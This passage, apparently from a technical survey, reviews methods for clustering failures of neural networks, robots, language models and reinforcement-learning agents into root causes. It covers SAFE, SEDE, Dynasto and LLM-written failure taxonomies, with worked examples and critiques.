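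SAFE then clusters the images with DBSCAN, choosing the radius and minimum number of neighbours automatically. To set the radius, it measures the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and takes the value at which they start to rise sharply. Suppose ten failures have nearest-neighbour distances of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 1.9 and 3.2. The distances rise slowly up to 0.6 and then jump to 1.9, so the radius is about 0.6. The last two images have no neighbour that close, so DBSCAN labels them as noise. To set the minimum number of neighbours, SAFE runs DBSCAN with several values and keeps the one with the highest silhouette score. In one run on the 1,580 head-pose failures, this gave a radius of 0.9, a minimum of nine neighbours, and 20 clusters.

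The radius depends only on the nearest neighbour, but an image needs nine neighbours within that radius to belong to the core of a cluster. In the head-pose runs, only about 22% of the failures were core images, and the rest lay at the edge of a cluster or outside all of them. In the gaze runs, 88% were core images. The same radius also applies to every cause, so images of a varied cause may be too spread out to form a cluster, while two causes with very similar images merge.

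Whether SAFE finds a rare cause depends on the second setting, the minimum number of images. Attaoui and colleagues show a cluster of ten images with the eye in an unusual position, all of which would have been labeled noise if the minimum had been 11. They expect the automatic choice to stay at ten or below in practice, but the silhouette score doesn't ensure that rare causes are kept. With a minimum of nine, a hazard that appears in four test images is likely to be labeled noise, and SAFE leaves noise out of the clusters it gives to the engineer.

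SAFE's cluster counts differ a lot from HUDD's on the same six tasks. The SAFE figures come from ten separately trained versions of each network, except for the face-point network.

| Task of the network | HUDD clusters | SAFE clusters (median) | SAFE range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 25 | 14–31 |
| Open or closed eyes | 14 | 26 | 21–33 |
| Head pose | 17 | 24 | 20–30 |
| Points on a face | 71 | 64 | one run |
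| Glasses | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 20 | 9 | 7–12 |

The glasses network is the extreme case, with 14 clusters under HUDD and two under SAFE in every run. SAFE changed the features, the compression and the clustering algorithm, so we can't tell from the table which change is responsible. It also used much less memory, at most 74 megabytes, while HUDD needed between 3.5 and 79 gigabytes, mainly to store heatmaps.

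Like HUDD, SAFE found clusters of straight-ahead eyes and unlikely face positions among the gaze network's failures. Among the head-pose failures, it put faces with one eye hidden and faces with the other eye hidden in separate clusters. Attaoui and colleagues think this separation is useful because an engineer may want to know which images the training set lacks. Whether the two clusters represent different defects depends on whether extra training images for one would also correct the failures in the other.

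### Adding the right and wrong answers

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also start from 512 VGG-16 features, but they add each image's correct class and the model's predicted class as two more features. They believed this would make the clusters better reflect the causes of errors. To give the algorithm more examples, they cluster failures from the training set as well as the test set. For one digit-reading network, they added 8,055 training failures to the 1,215 test failures. UMAP compresses the 514 features, and HDBSCAN forms the clusters.

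To illustrate the two labels, suppose we describe three misread digits by stroke thickness and slant, each scaled from 0 to 1.

| Image | Thickness | Slant | Correct digit | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7 | 1 |

By appearance alone, A is 0.1 away from C and 0.5 away from B, so A and C belong together. Now add the labels, divided by 9 so that they also run from 0 to 1. A and B have the same labels and stay 0.5 apart. The distance between A and C becomes

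$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0^2 + \left(\tfrac{3}{9}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^2} \approx 0.95$$

A now belongs with B, because both are 4s that the model read as 9s.

With 512 appearance features instead of two, the labels affect the distance much less. If A and C differed by 0.1 in every feature, they would be 2.26 apart without the labels and 2.45 apart with them. But if the labels kept their original values from 0 to 9, the distance would be 8.84. The scale of the two labels can therefore determine whether the clusters follow appearance or pairs of confused classes.

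If each label is a single number, the numbering of the classes can also affect the clusters. CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the study, contains small photographs in ten classes. In its usual numbering, aeroplanes are 0, cars are 1 and lorries are 9, so a failure on a car counts as closer to one on an aeroplane than to one on a lorry.

Ten classes allow 90 combinations of a right and a wrong answer. Of the six models in the study, one had 85 clusters and the other five had between 137 and 187. For those five, at least one combination must appear in more than one cluster, so appearance must still have some influence on the clustering.

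The tendency to group failures by confused pair is helpful for some causes but not others. Some handwritten 4s look like 9s because the top is nearly closed, so the pair of labels is a clue to the cause. But blur can make many digits look like many others, so the labels would scatter the blurred images across clusters. The labels would also tend to separate the images of eyes looking straight ahead, because the gaze network gave two different wrong answers for them.

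Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried several combinations of settings for UMAP and HDBSCAN and kept those with the best silhouette score and the best score on a similar measure designed for density-based clusters. They also looked at plots of the feature values and found that the images in most clusters shared a pattern. Because the clusters were formed from these features, one would expect such patterns in any successful clustering, whatever caused the failures. Similarly, if the scores were calculated on UMAP's output, a setting that packs points more tightly could raise them without making the causes any more distinct.

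The researchers deleted the noise points, which made up only 3% to 9% of each model's test failures. UMAP may partly explain this low share, because it links each image to its nearest neighbours, however distant, and can therefore pull isolated images into groups before HDBSCAN identifies outliers.

### Can appearance reveal a cause?

It is puzzling that either pipeline works, because VGG-16 has no connection to the failing model and its features describe only what an image looks like. In SAFE, the failing model determines which images are analyzed but not how they are grouped. If two gaze networks failed on exactly the same images, one because its training set was too small and the other because it was missing a layer, SAFE would produce the same clusters for both. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' pipeline would too, if both networks also gave the same wrong answers.

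The main argument for grouping failures by appearance is that similar inputs tend to fail alike. A network usually treats images that look almost the same in much the same way, so if it fails on one dark face with the head turned, it will probably fail on the next one. If both failures come from a shortage of such faces in training, appearance is a good guide to the defect. This worked for the straight-ahead eyes, which look alike and fail for the same reason. SAFE found them without any information about the network.

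An outside extractor may have an advantage when the failing network ignores something important. Attaoui and colleagues think VGG-16's features capture eye shapes, edges and corners that heatmaps miss. Safety engineers also need conditions they can recognise in a picture, and features based on appearance are more likely to lead to those. Attaoui and colleagues later compared 99 pipelines, and the best one used an outside extractor. An outside extractor may also be the only option for a supplier's proprietary network.

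The argument has two weak points, though. First, SAFE measures similarity with VGG-16's features, which were learned from photographs of everyday objects. A one-degree change in gaze can put an eye in a different class while barely changing these features, and a different face can change them a lot without affecting the gaze network's answer. Second, any collection of images has groups in it. If we ran SAFE on the images the gaze network got right, it would presumably find clusters there too, perhaps of similar faces or lighting. So a neat cluster of failures may only reflect how the dataset is put together.

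Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested something close to this second worry. They clustered the whole test set, including the images the model got right. They then drew 60 random samples of each of several sizes and counted the failure clusters and ordinary clusters that each sample covered. If the failure clusters were just copies of the ordinary ones, the two counts should rise together. For two models and four sample sizes, they found no significant positive correlation.

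This is mildly reassuring, but the counts could be unrelated even if every failure cluster lay inside an ordinary group of similar images. I'd put more weight on failure rates. If 60% of all images that resemble a cluster fail, against 5% of images overall, their shared appearance is probably related to the failures. If the rate is 5% in both cases, the cluster reflects which images in the dataset look alike rather than where the model is more likely to fail.

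### Written explanations of robot failures

Written descriptions can help group failures that look different but have the same cause. Videos of a robot dropping a pot and a robot dropping an egg look quite different, but short descriptions of them might be nearly the same. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses this idea to sort recordings of robot failures into named types.

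The method first shortens each video. It starts at the moment of failure and moves backwards and forwards, keeping a frame only when it differs enough from the last frame kept. It compares frames using CLIP, a network that turns images into feature vectors. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the frames and writes a summary of the scene and a plausible cause of the failure. For robots that handle objects, the model also receives the task and the robot's plan, which helps it distinguish a bad plan from a good plan carried out badly.

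The next step uses a language model, o4-mini, instead of distances. The model reads all the explanations and proposes a set of failure types, each with a name, a description and keywords. It also chooses the number of types. Because the result is sensitive to the wording of the instructions, the method repeats this step with several rephrasings, and the model merges the results into one list. Finally, the model assigns each explanation to the types that fit it best and marks those that fit none as outliers.

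Gupta and colleagues tried this on three sets of failures. For kitchen robots, the failure types included failed grasps and drops, wrong choices of tool or container, and misidentified objects. For 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses, all from cars with human drivers, they included rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes. For a robot that navigates offices, they included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps. These types mix triggering conditions, such as featureless walls, with errors inside the robot's processing, such as misidentified objects, and outcomes that could have many causes, such as rear-end collisions.

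The kitchen recordings come from RoboFail, a dataset for which experts had already defined eight failure types. Gupta and colleagues used it to compare their method with BERTopic, a standard tool that converts texts into feature vectors, clusters them and lists typical words for each cluster. Given the same explanations of 100 simulated failures, BERTopic formed four clusters. One cluster's words included "bread", "slice" and "toaster", and another's included "remote", "laptop" and "television". BERTopic had apparently grouped the failures largely by the objects involved, much as VGG-16 might group them by how the kitchen looks.

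To put numbers on the comparison, a language model rated the similarity $S_{ij}$ between each discovered type $i$ and each expert type $j$ from 0 to 1. With $L$ discovered types and $N = 8$ expert types, they calculated

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i}\max_j S_{ij}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\max_i S_{ij}$$

Precision is high if every discovered type resembles some expert type, and coverage is high if every expert type has a counterpart. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two.

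| Method | Precision | Coverage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with descriptions by a language model | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| New method, average single run | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| New method, merged runs | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

The merged version scores clearly highest, but a single run scores slightly below BERTopic with better descriptions. Much of the advantage therefore comes from merging several runs, not just from clustering with a language model. The scores also compare one set of failure types with another, without checking which failures were assigned to each type. The model that built the taxonomy, o4-mini, was also the judge, so it may have favoured its own way of describing failures.

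In a separate test of assigning explanations to the finished types, the language model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of wrong and missed assignments) of 86%. Assigning each explanation to the type with the most similar feature vector scored 32%.

### When the explanation is wrong

These methods cluster explanations, some of which are false. Gemini's explanations agreed with the expert's for 76% of the simulated kitchen failures and 57% of the real ones, as judged by a language model. The other models that Gupta and colleagues tried agreed with the expert on between 10% and 46% of the simulated failures.

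Suppose a robot drops a pot because its grip is too weak, but the model's explanation is that the robot failed to recognise the pot. The failure then goes into the cluster for misidentified objects. That cluster still looks coherent because its explanations agree, and an engineer might collect thousands of new images of pots without improving the grip. A mistaken explanation doesn't affect the grouping if the true cause falls under the same type, such as when the model names the wrong dropped object. But about a quarter of explanations are wrong in simulation and over two-fifths on real robots, so a fair number of failures probably end up in the wrong cluster.

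The list of types can still be complete, because an expert type needs only a few correct explanations to appear on it. This may be why coverage reached 1.0 despite the errors. The frequencies are less trustworthy, especially if the errors are systematic. If a model often attributes failures to perception when the cause isn't visible, it will create a large perception cluster even if the robot's perception rarely failed.

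We also can't detect wrong explanations by checking whether they sound right. On the real kitchen failures, one model's explanations were more similar on average to the experts' text than Gemini's were (0.69 against 0.63, by cosine similarity of feature vectors), yet the judge found that only 13% of that model's explanations named the same cause as the experts. "The robot dropped the pot" and "the robot did not see the pot" share most of their words but give different causes. Any method that clusters explanations by the similarity of their text has the same problem.

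Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models may produce plausible but incorrect explanations, and suggest checking causes in simulation. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) clusters every sentence of the failing model's own written solutions, rather than a second model's account of them. The clusters represent types of step, such as calculating a total cost, and the method checks how often each type occurs in a wrong solution. But it marks every sentence in a wrong solution as part of the failure, so a harmless step that often precedes a difficult one will look unreliable.

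### Newer systems for language models and agents

In 2026 several groups applied written explanations to failures of language models, whose inputs are often only text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbeLLM* that clustering the questions alone tends to group them by subject, which mixes different kinds of error. Their system therefore joins each question to a description of how the model's answer differs from the correct one, converts the combined text into a feature vector and clusters the vectors with HDBSCAN. Subject still seems to affect the clusters, since one is about "Hyperfine Splitting", a topic in atomic physics. HDBSCAN left 32% to 51% of the failures unclustered as noise, depending on the model.

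Their system does have a good way of describing the clusters it finds. It gives a language model typical failures from the centre of a cluster, along with failures from its edge, each paired with the most similar question the failing model got right. The contrast helps show where the weakness stops, which a list of failures alone can't do. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tests a related approach, in which a language model looks for differences between the questions a model got wrong and those it got right.

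Other systems try to keep the subject matter of failures from affecting the groups from the start. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to find the first major error in each wrong answer, because later errors often follow from it. The model gives the error a short label, and the system sorts only these labels into categories. From about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, it produced 17 broad categories, including computation errors and missing required elements. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) instructs a language model to group failures by mechanism, not by wording or topic, and to use an existing cluster wherever one fits. The first few failures may therefore strongly influence the final list of clusters.

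*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of language models working together, forbids words such as "verification" and "communicate" in cluster names because they would fit almost any failure of teamwork. This makes the names more informative, but k-means forms the clusters before they are named, so the rule can't fix a cluster that mixes unrelated failures.

Broad categories can hide many different problems. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted 961 failures of agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps, into eight fixed categories, and 264 fell under "incomplete work". The paper's own method divided those 264 into 163 groups. It separated agents that planned an action but never took it from agents that did the work but never saved the file, two problems that would need different corrections. But the groups averaged fewer than two failures each, so they save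 an engineer little reading.

Huang and colleagues link two failures if their written causes are similar enough, and a language model decides many of the doubtful cases. Grouping failures by these links alone worked poorly, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even when A and C have little in common. One such chain contained 650 of the 961 failures. The method therefore also requires the average similarity within a group to exceed the similarity between any member and any outsider by a set margin, which raised the number of groups from 23 to 505. DBSCAN can form chains in the same way.

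There may be no single right level of detail for the groups. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) holds that there is no hidden true taxonomy of failures to recover, and Gupta and colleagues likewise write that no single taxonomy is canonical. That seems right for descriptions, which people can make as broad or narrow as they like. It is less clearly true of defects, because how people describe two failures doesn't affect whether one correction stops both.

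One advantage of written explanations over feature vectors is that they can be tested. *TRUE* (2026) adds a suspected source of failure to problems that a model solved, or removes it from problems that the model got wrong, and measures the effect. The agent study tests explanations on new tasks. For example, if an agent seems to have failed because it computed a result but did not save it, the system builds other tasks that require saving a result, with different data or file formats, and runs the same agent on them.

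Of 119 explanations tested this way, 94 had the minimum of three new tasks. For 48 of these, about half, the error didn't recur in any new task. Only 20 met the standard for a recurring behaviour, which required the error to recur in at least two-thirds of the tasks, and the other 26 fell in between. An error that doesn't recur may still have had the stated cause, since agents behave somewhat randomly and the new tasks may have missed the condition that mattered. Even so, clustering untested explanations by how similar they sound could group many that have no support beyond the failure that prompted them.

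## Grouping failures by simulator parameters and agent behaviour

A simulator generates each scenario from numerical settings, so an engineer can describe a simulated failure by its settings instead of by a heatmap, a feature vector or text. If a cluster's description is "head turned by more than 50 degrees", the engineer can generate new images that match it and test the network on them. For a network that processes single images, the settings determine the whole input. A system that acts over time, such as a driving controller, also affects what happens next, so the settings describe only the start of a failing scenario.

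### Start, trajectory and outcome

Suppose we test a driving controller on a simulated two-lane road with one other car. In one run, the other car starts 60 metres ahead in the next lane, cuts in front of the tested car and brakes. The tested car brakes too late and hits it. In a second run, the other car starts 20 metres behind, overtakes, cuts in and brakes, and the tested car again brakes too late and hits it. In a third run, the other car starts 60 metres ahead again, but the tested car changes lanes and hits its side.

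| Run | Other car's start | Events | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in from ahead | 60 m ahead | other car cuts in and brakes | rear-end collision |
| Cut-in from behind | 20 m behind | other car overtakes, cuts in and brakes | rear-end collision |
| Side collision | 60 m ahead | tested car changes lanes | side collision |

Clustering these failures by starting configuration groups the cut-in from ahead with the side collision, while clustering them by outcome groups the two cut-ins together. Clustering by trajectory (the cars' positions over time) could produce either grouping, because the two cut-ins differ at first and then converge.

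The right grouping depends on the defect. If the controller always brakes too late, the two cut-ins have the same defect and the starting position is irrelevant. But if the controller handles overtaking cars badly because its training included few of them, the cut-in from behind could need its own correction.

### SEDE

SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs), which Fahmy and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses simulator settings to describe clusters of photographs on which a network fails. A photograph has no such settings, so SEDE finds simulated images that resemble it. Fahmy and colleagues tried SEDE on two networks that classify head pose and one that locates points on a face. They had trained all three mostly on simulated images, fine-tuned them on photographs and tested them on other photographs. One simulator has 13 settings, including the head's angles and the lamp's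 position, and a more realistic one has 23, including age and skin texture.

SEDE first runs HUDD on the failing photographs, which gave 31 clusters for the three networks. For each cluster, it then runs three searches with genetic algorithms. Each search maintains a population of 25 candidate lists of simulator settings, repeatedly combining and altering them and keeping the better ones.

The first search looks for varied images that belong to the cluster. To decide whether an image belongs, SEDE compares its heatmap with that of the cluster's medoid, the photograph with the smallest average distance to the others:

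$$r = \frac{d(\text{image}, \text{medoid})}{\max_{y \in C} d(y, \text{medoid})}$$

Here $C$ is the cluster and $d$ is the distance between heatmaps. An image with $r \le 1$ is no further from the medoid than the cluster's most distant photograph, so it counts as a member. Once all 25 candidates are members, the algorithm favours settings that differ from one another. This should let irrelevant properties, such as eye colour, vary freely.

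The next search stays within the cluster and finds a failing image close to each of these varied images. The last search pairs each failing image with one that has similar settings but that the network gets right. Together the three searches took an average of 80 hours per cluster with the simpler simulator and 400 hours with the realistic one.

SEDE then gives the settings of the failing and passing images to PART, an algorithm that learns a list of if-then rules. The program applies the rules in order and stops at the first one that fits. One example from the head-pose networks has five rules:

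1. If the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, the network fails.
2. If it is turned by less than 13.34 degrees, the network is correct.
3. If it is tilted by more than 60 degrees and turned by more than 30, the network fails.
4. If it is tilted by 60 degrees or less, the network is correct.
5. In all other cases, the network fails.

SEDE combines the rules that predict failure into a logical expression. It also adds the range of any setting that PART left out, as observed in the failing images. In this example, all the failing images show a head pitched upwards by more than 10 degrees. The expression simplifies to

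$$\text{pitch} > 10 \;\wedge\; \bigl(\text{turn} > 50.34 \;\vee\; (\text{turn} \ge 13.34 \,\wedge\, \text{tilt} > 60)\bigr)$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or".

The "or" means this cluster has two triggering conditions, a head turned far to the side and a head turned less far but strongly tilted. These may or may not share a defect. In the driving example, a rule about starting positions would also need an "or", even if late braking causes both collisions, because the other car starts either well ahead or behind.

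The condition on pitch is less certain than the others. PART left it out because the passing images, which SEDE generated to resemble the failing ones, also show heads pitched upwards. These images therefore can't show whether an upward pitch is necessary for the failure or merely common in the cluster.

### Testing the expressions

SEDE could not describe every cluster. It found matching simulated images for 27 of the 31, but for one of those 27, none of the matching images caused a failure. Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the photographs in that cluster fail because of jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. SEDE's expressions can only include causes that the simulator has a setting for.

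For each of the remaining 26 clusters, they generated 500 new images with random settings within the expression's ranges. They compared the network's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on random simulated images.

| Network | Expressions | Accuracy on random images | Accuracy on matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 7 | 87.0% | 6.2–79.8% |
| Head pose, realistic simulator | 10 | 85.2% | 34.0–66.6% |
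| Points on a face | 9 | 43.2% | 2.0–39.2% |

Accuracy was significantly lower for 25 of the 26 expressions. This tests the descriptions because Fahmy and colleagues set the conditions and then observed whether the network failed. An engineer who only looks at a cluster and notices that the heads are turned has not tested whether that explains the failures.

The expressions vary a lot in how well they predict failure. The best one for the head-pose networks describes images on which they fail 93.8% of the time, compared with 13% for random images. The worst describes images on which the network fails only 20.2% of the time, so that expression probably leaves out something important.

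The test also can't show which parts of an expression matter, because the random images differ from the matching ones in every setting at once. One could check whether pitch matters in the example by generating level heads with the same turn and tilt. The test also didn't check whether the network fails on the new images for the same reason as on the photographs. It counted every failure, whatever the heatmap, and the network may fail on a simulated face for reasons that don't apply to a real one.

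Fahmy and colleagues also used the expressions to generate training data, with 50 images per cluster. Retraining on these images raised accuracy on photographs from 51.0% to 69.7% for the head-pose network with the realistic simulator, from 51.7% to 56.2% for the other head-pose network, and from 80.1% to 86.1% for the face-point network. The same number of random simulated images raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points for the first network and lowered it for the other two. The expressions therefore identify images that are useful for training. But the researchers retrained on all the clusters together, so the gains don't show whether each cluster has its own defect.

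The head-pose clusters may share a root cause. As in the 2020 study, the test images showed an unfamiliar face, because the photographs used to adjust those two networks were all of a different person. The expressions would still describe head angles and lighting, so an engineer who read them might never suspect the unfamiliar face.

### Clustering configurations and trajectories

Much of the work on systems that act over time concerns agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that testers should look for diverse faults in such agents rather than maximise the number of similar failures, such as car crashes. They describe each test by the agent's behaviour, which starting parameters such as an object's position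 don't capture.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) measures the diversity of failures by both simulator parameters and agent behaviour. The paper's tool, Indago, looks for configurations in which an agent fails. It trains a small network on successes and failures from the agent's own training, then searches for new configurations that the network predicts will be difficult. Indago runs only the most promising ones in the simulator, which saves time.

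They tested one agent that parks a car, one that makes a humanoid robot walk, and one that drives a car along a track. A parking configuration consists of 24 numbers that give the target space, the car's heading and position, and which of the 20 spaces are occupied. A driving configuration consists of 12 instructions that define the shape of the track.

To compare search methods, Biagiola and Tonella pooled all of an agent's failures and clustered them with k-means, once by starting configuration to measure input diversity and once by trajectory to measure output diversity. The trajectory is the car's position or the robot's height over time.

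They then calculated two numbers for each search method. Coverage is the share of clusters that contain at least one of the method's failures. (It doesn't involve known causes, unlike the coverage used to evaluate root cause clusters.) Entropy measures how evenly the method's failures are spread over the clusters. If $p_i$ is the share of them in cluster $i$ and there are $k$ clusters, the entropy is

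$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where an empty cluster adds nothing to the sum. Suppose a method finds eight failures, and four clusters contain 4, 2, 1 and 1 of them. The shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so the sum gives $0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75$. Dividing by $\log_2 4 = 2$ gives an entropy of 0.875, or 87.5%. Coverage is 100%, since no cluster is empty. If all eight failures were in one cluster, entropy would be zero and coverage 25%.

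The two kinds of diversity have little relation to each other in these results. The table gives averages over ten runs for two of Indago's search methods, both of which start from failures that occurred during training. Hill climbing improves one configuration step by step, while the genetic algorithm works with a population of configurations.

| Agent and search method | Failures | Input entropy | Output entropy |
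|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, genetic algorithm | 42 | 97.6% | 12.7% |
| Driving, hill climbing | 11 | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| Parking, genetic algorithm | 27 | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| Parking, hill climbing | 13 | 93.2% | 58.9% |

In driving, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures on tracks spread almost evenly across the clusters, but most of the trajectories fell into one cluster. These failures resemble the two cut-ins, which begin differently and end the same way. In parking, nearly all the starting configurations the algorithm found were in one cluster, but they led to somewhat more varied trajectories, like the cut-in from ahead and the side collision. Counting only clusters of configurations would give quite a different impression of these agents from counting only clusters of trajectories.

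Both counts also depend on the clustering. Biagiola and Tonella start with two clusters and accept a larger number only if it raises the silhouette score by at least 20%. If two clusters score above 0.83, they can't accept a larger number, because the score can't exceed 1. For parking configurations, this rule seems to have resulted in two clusters every time. One method had an average coverage of exactly 50% and an entropy of zero, which is only possible if every run had two clusters and all the method's failures were in the same one. Two clusters may be enough to compare search methods, but they are unlikely to separate all the reasons why a car fails to park.

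Biagiola and Tonella resumed each agent's training on all the failing configurations, and the agents learned to handle them. The failures were therefore not due to impossible tasks, such as a parking space that no car could reach. But since the agents trained on all the failures together, we don't know whether training on one cluster would have helped with another.

### When each cluster counts as a failure type

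Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, extend Indago to search for configurations that are both likely to cause failure and different from those already chosen. They reduce the failure trajectories with PCA, cluster them with k-means, and choose the number of clusters by the same 20% rule. They write that each cluster "corresponds to a distinct failure type", whereas Biagiola and Tonella use clusters to measure diversity.

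They use the number of these types to compare search tools. In parking, the new method found a median of ten failures in seven clusters, while Indago found 14.5 failures in five. In driving, the new method had a median of 5.5 clusters and Indago had three. The new method seems to find more varied trajectories for these two agents, but not for the walking robot, where both methods had a median of one cluster.

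But different trajectories don't necessarily mean different types of failure, partly because of how both studies prepare the data. K-means needs lists of equal length, and an agent that crashes early has a shorter trajectory than one that crashes late, so the researchers fill the missing steps with zeros (zero-padding). The distance between two trajectories then depends heavily on when each one ended.

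Suppose two cars follow the same path until one of them crashes about 300 metres from the simulator's origin. The other stays about 300 metres from the origin for ten more steps, then crashes too. For those ten steps, the algorithm compares the second car's positions with zeros, so the distance between the trajectories is about $\sqrt{10} \times 300 \approx 949$ metres. Two cars that drive side by side for 40 steps, four metres apart, have a distance of only $\sqrt{40} \times 4 \approx 25$ metres.

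The clusters may therefore partly separate early crashes from late ones. PCA wouldn't necessarily help, since the padding adds a lot of variation. In our example, the cut-in from behind takes longer because the other car has to overtake first, so it could count as a different type of failure from the cut-in from ahead even if the controller made the same mistake in both. Neither study checked whether the failures in a cluster had a common cause, so the clusters are evidence only of variety.

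### Clustering by events

A description of the events in a failure is less sensitive to exact positions. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses such descriptions to cluster collisions on a simulated two-lane highway. The method trains a second car to provoke collisions with the tested car, then replays the second car's successful manoeuvres from other starting positions and speeds to find more collisions.

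A car that is trained to provoke collisions will sometimes cause crashes that no driver could avoid, so Dynasto keeps only those in which the other car left enough room. If both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the required gap in the same lane is

$$d = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5$$

where $v_f$ is the speed of the following car and $v_l$ that of the leading car. The term $0.2\,v_f$ is the distance that the following car covers during a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the last 5 metres are a minimum gap. If the tested car drives at 25 metres per second and the other car cuts in at 20, the gap must be at least $22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5$ metres. A collision after a cut-in at 35 metres can count as a valid failure of the tested car, but one after a cut-in at 25 metres can't. Dynasto applies a similar check when the other car brakes. This rules out one cause, reckless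 driving by the other car, before the clustering begins.

Next, Dynasto removes duplicates. It describes each collision by the relative positions and speeds of the cars in the last eight steps, and treats two collisions as the same if these numbers are close enough. Humeniuk and colleagues set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand. Our two cut-ins would probably count as duplicates if their last eight steps were nearly the same, since the comparison ignores where the cars started. Merging them makes sense if the defect is late braking, but it hides that two different starting positions lead to the collision. A safety engineer would want to know this when estimating how often the collision will happen on the road.

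For the remaining collisions, Dynasto records an event code at each step. Among others, 6 means that the other car cuts in, 7 that it brakes in the same lane, 1 that the tested car changes lanes beside the other car and hits it, 999 that the cars collide, and 0 that nothing notable happens. If our two cut-ins differed enough in speed to survive the removal of duplicates, the three runs might look like this:

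| Run | Event codes |
|---|---|
| Cut-in from ahead | 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 |
| Cut-in from behind | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 7, 7, 999 |
| Side collision | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 999 |

Dynasto compares two sequences by their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of code insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. The two cut-ins have the same events in the same order, but their distance is 4 because the one from behind has four more quiet steps at the start. The distance between the cut-in from ahead and the side collision is only 3, because only the 6 and the two 7s need replacing. A difference in timing can therefore still outweigh a difference in events. Leaving out the zeros would reduce the distance between the two cut-ins to 0.

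The clustering algorithm may partly make up for this. Dynasto links each collision to its nearest neighbours and uses the Leiden algorithm to find groups with many internal links and few external ones. If other cut-ins have one, two or three extra quiet steps, they can connect our two cut-ins through a series of small differences. Leiden also assigns every collision to a group, whereas DBSCAN can label some as noise.

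Clustering reduced about 200 distinct failures per controller to about 12 groups. Humeniuk and colleagues watched videos of failures and saw controllers that failed to brake behind a slowing car, merged too close in front of another car, or followed another car's lane change and hit it. They sorted the main patterns into two broad categories, unsafe sideways manoeuvres and inadequate braking or speed control.

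The number 12 partly reflects the researchers' judgement, because they chose the number of neighbours and the distance measure so that the algorithm would reproduce seven groups in a labelled set of about 100 scenarios. The clusters probably match what a person would call the same kind of collision, but the researchers didn't try to fix the failures in any of them. Different clusters may share a cause. Both controllers earned a reward for driving fast during training, which could contribute to both late braking and hasty lane changes. Changing the reward might reduce the failures in many of the 12 clusters at once.

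### Failure regions that different agents share

A cluster of failures may also depend more on the task than on the particular agent. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) looked for such clusters in three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a moving cart, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. For each problem, they trained three agents, each with a different algorithm, using eight algorithms in all. They tested each agent from up to 100,000 starting configurations and plotted where it failed.

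In each problem, all three agents had dense blocks of failures in similar regions of the configuration space. Lin and colleagues had used the task definition to predict roughly where these blocks would be. For example, the car in the valley has to build up momentum, so it should struggle most if it starts near the bottom at low speed. For one of the valley agents, though, the failures were centred some way up the slope from the predicted point. The plots also show isolated failures outside the blocks.

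The blocks suggest that some starting configurations are difficult for almost any agent, while the isolated failures may come from quirks in a single agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. A clustering method that groups failures by configuration would find the blocks easily, but its clusters might mostly reflect how difficult the task is. DBSCAN would tend to discard the isolated failures as noise, although they may be more informative about the individual agent.

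A difficult task can trigger a failure, but the difficulty is not itself a defect. Lin and colleagues confirmed that other agents could solve even the hardest configurations, so the failures are avoidable. Agents trained with different algorithms can also have the same defect if they share a reward or if their training includes too few difficult starts. The evidence that agents fail in the same regions comes from comparing plots by eye. A firmer test would run each agent on the exact configurations where another failed and count how many failures recur.

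The same comparison could help with the driving example. If several controllers trained with different algorithms all hit the car that cuts in, an engineer should look first at what they have in common, such as the reward or the traffic they trained in. If only one controller hits it, and only when the other car comes from behind, the cause is more likely to be something that controller learned. Dynasto's results include such a case. Humeniuk and colleagues tested two controllers trained in different traffic and found a pattern that only one of them showed. That controller moves over to avoid the other car, then changes lanes again while the car is still beside it.

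## When a shared characteristic is evidence of a cause

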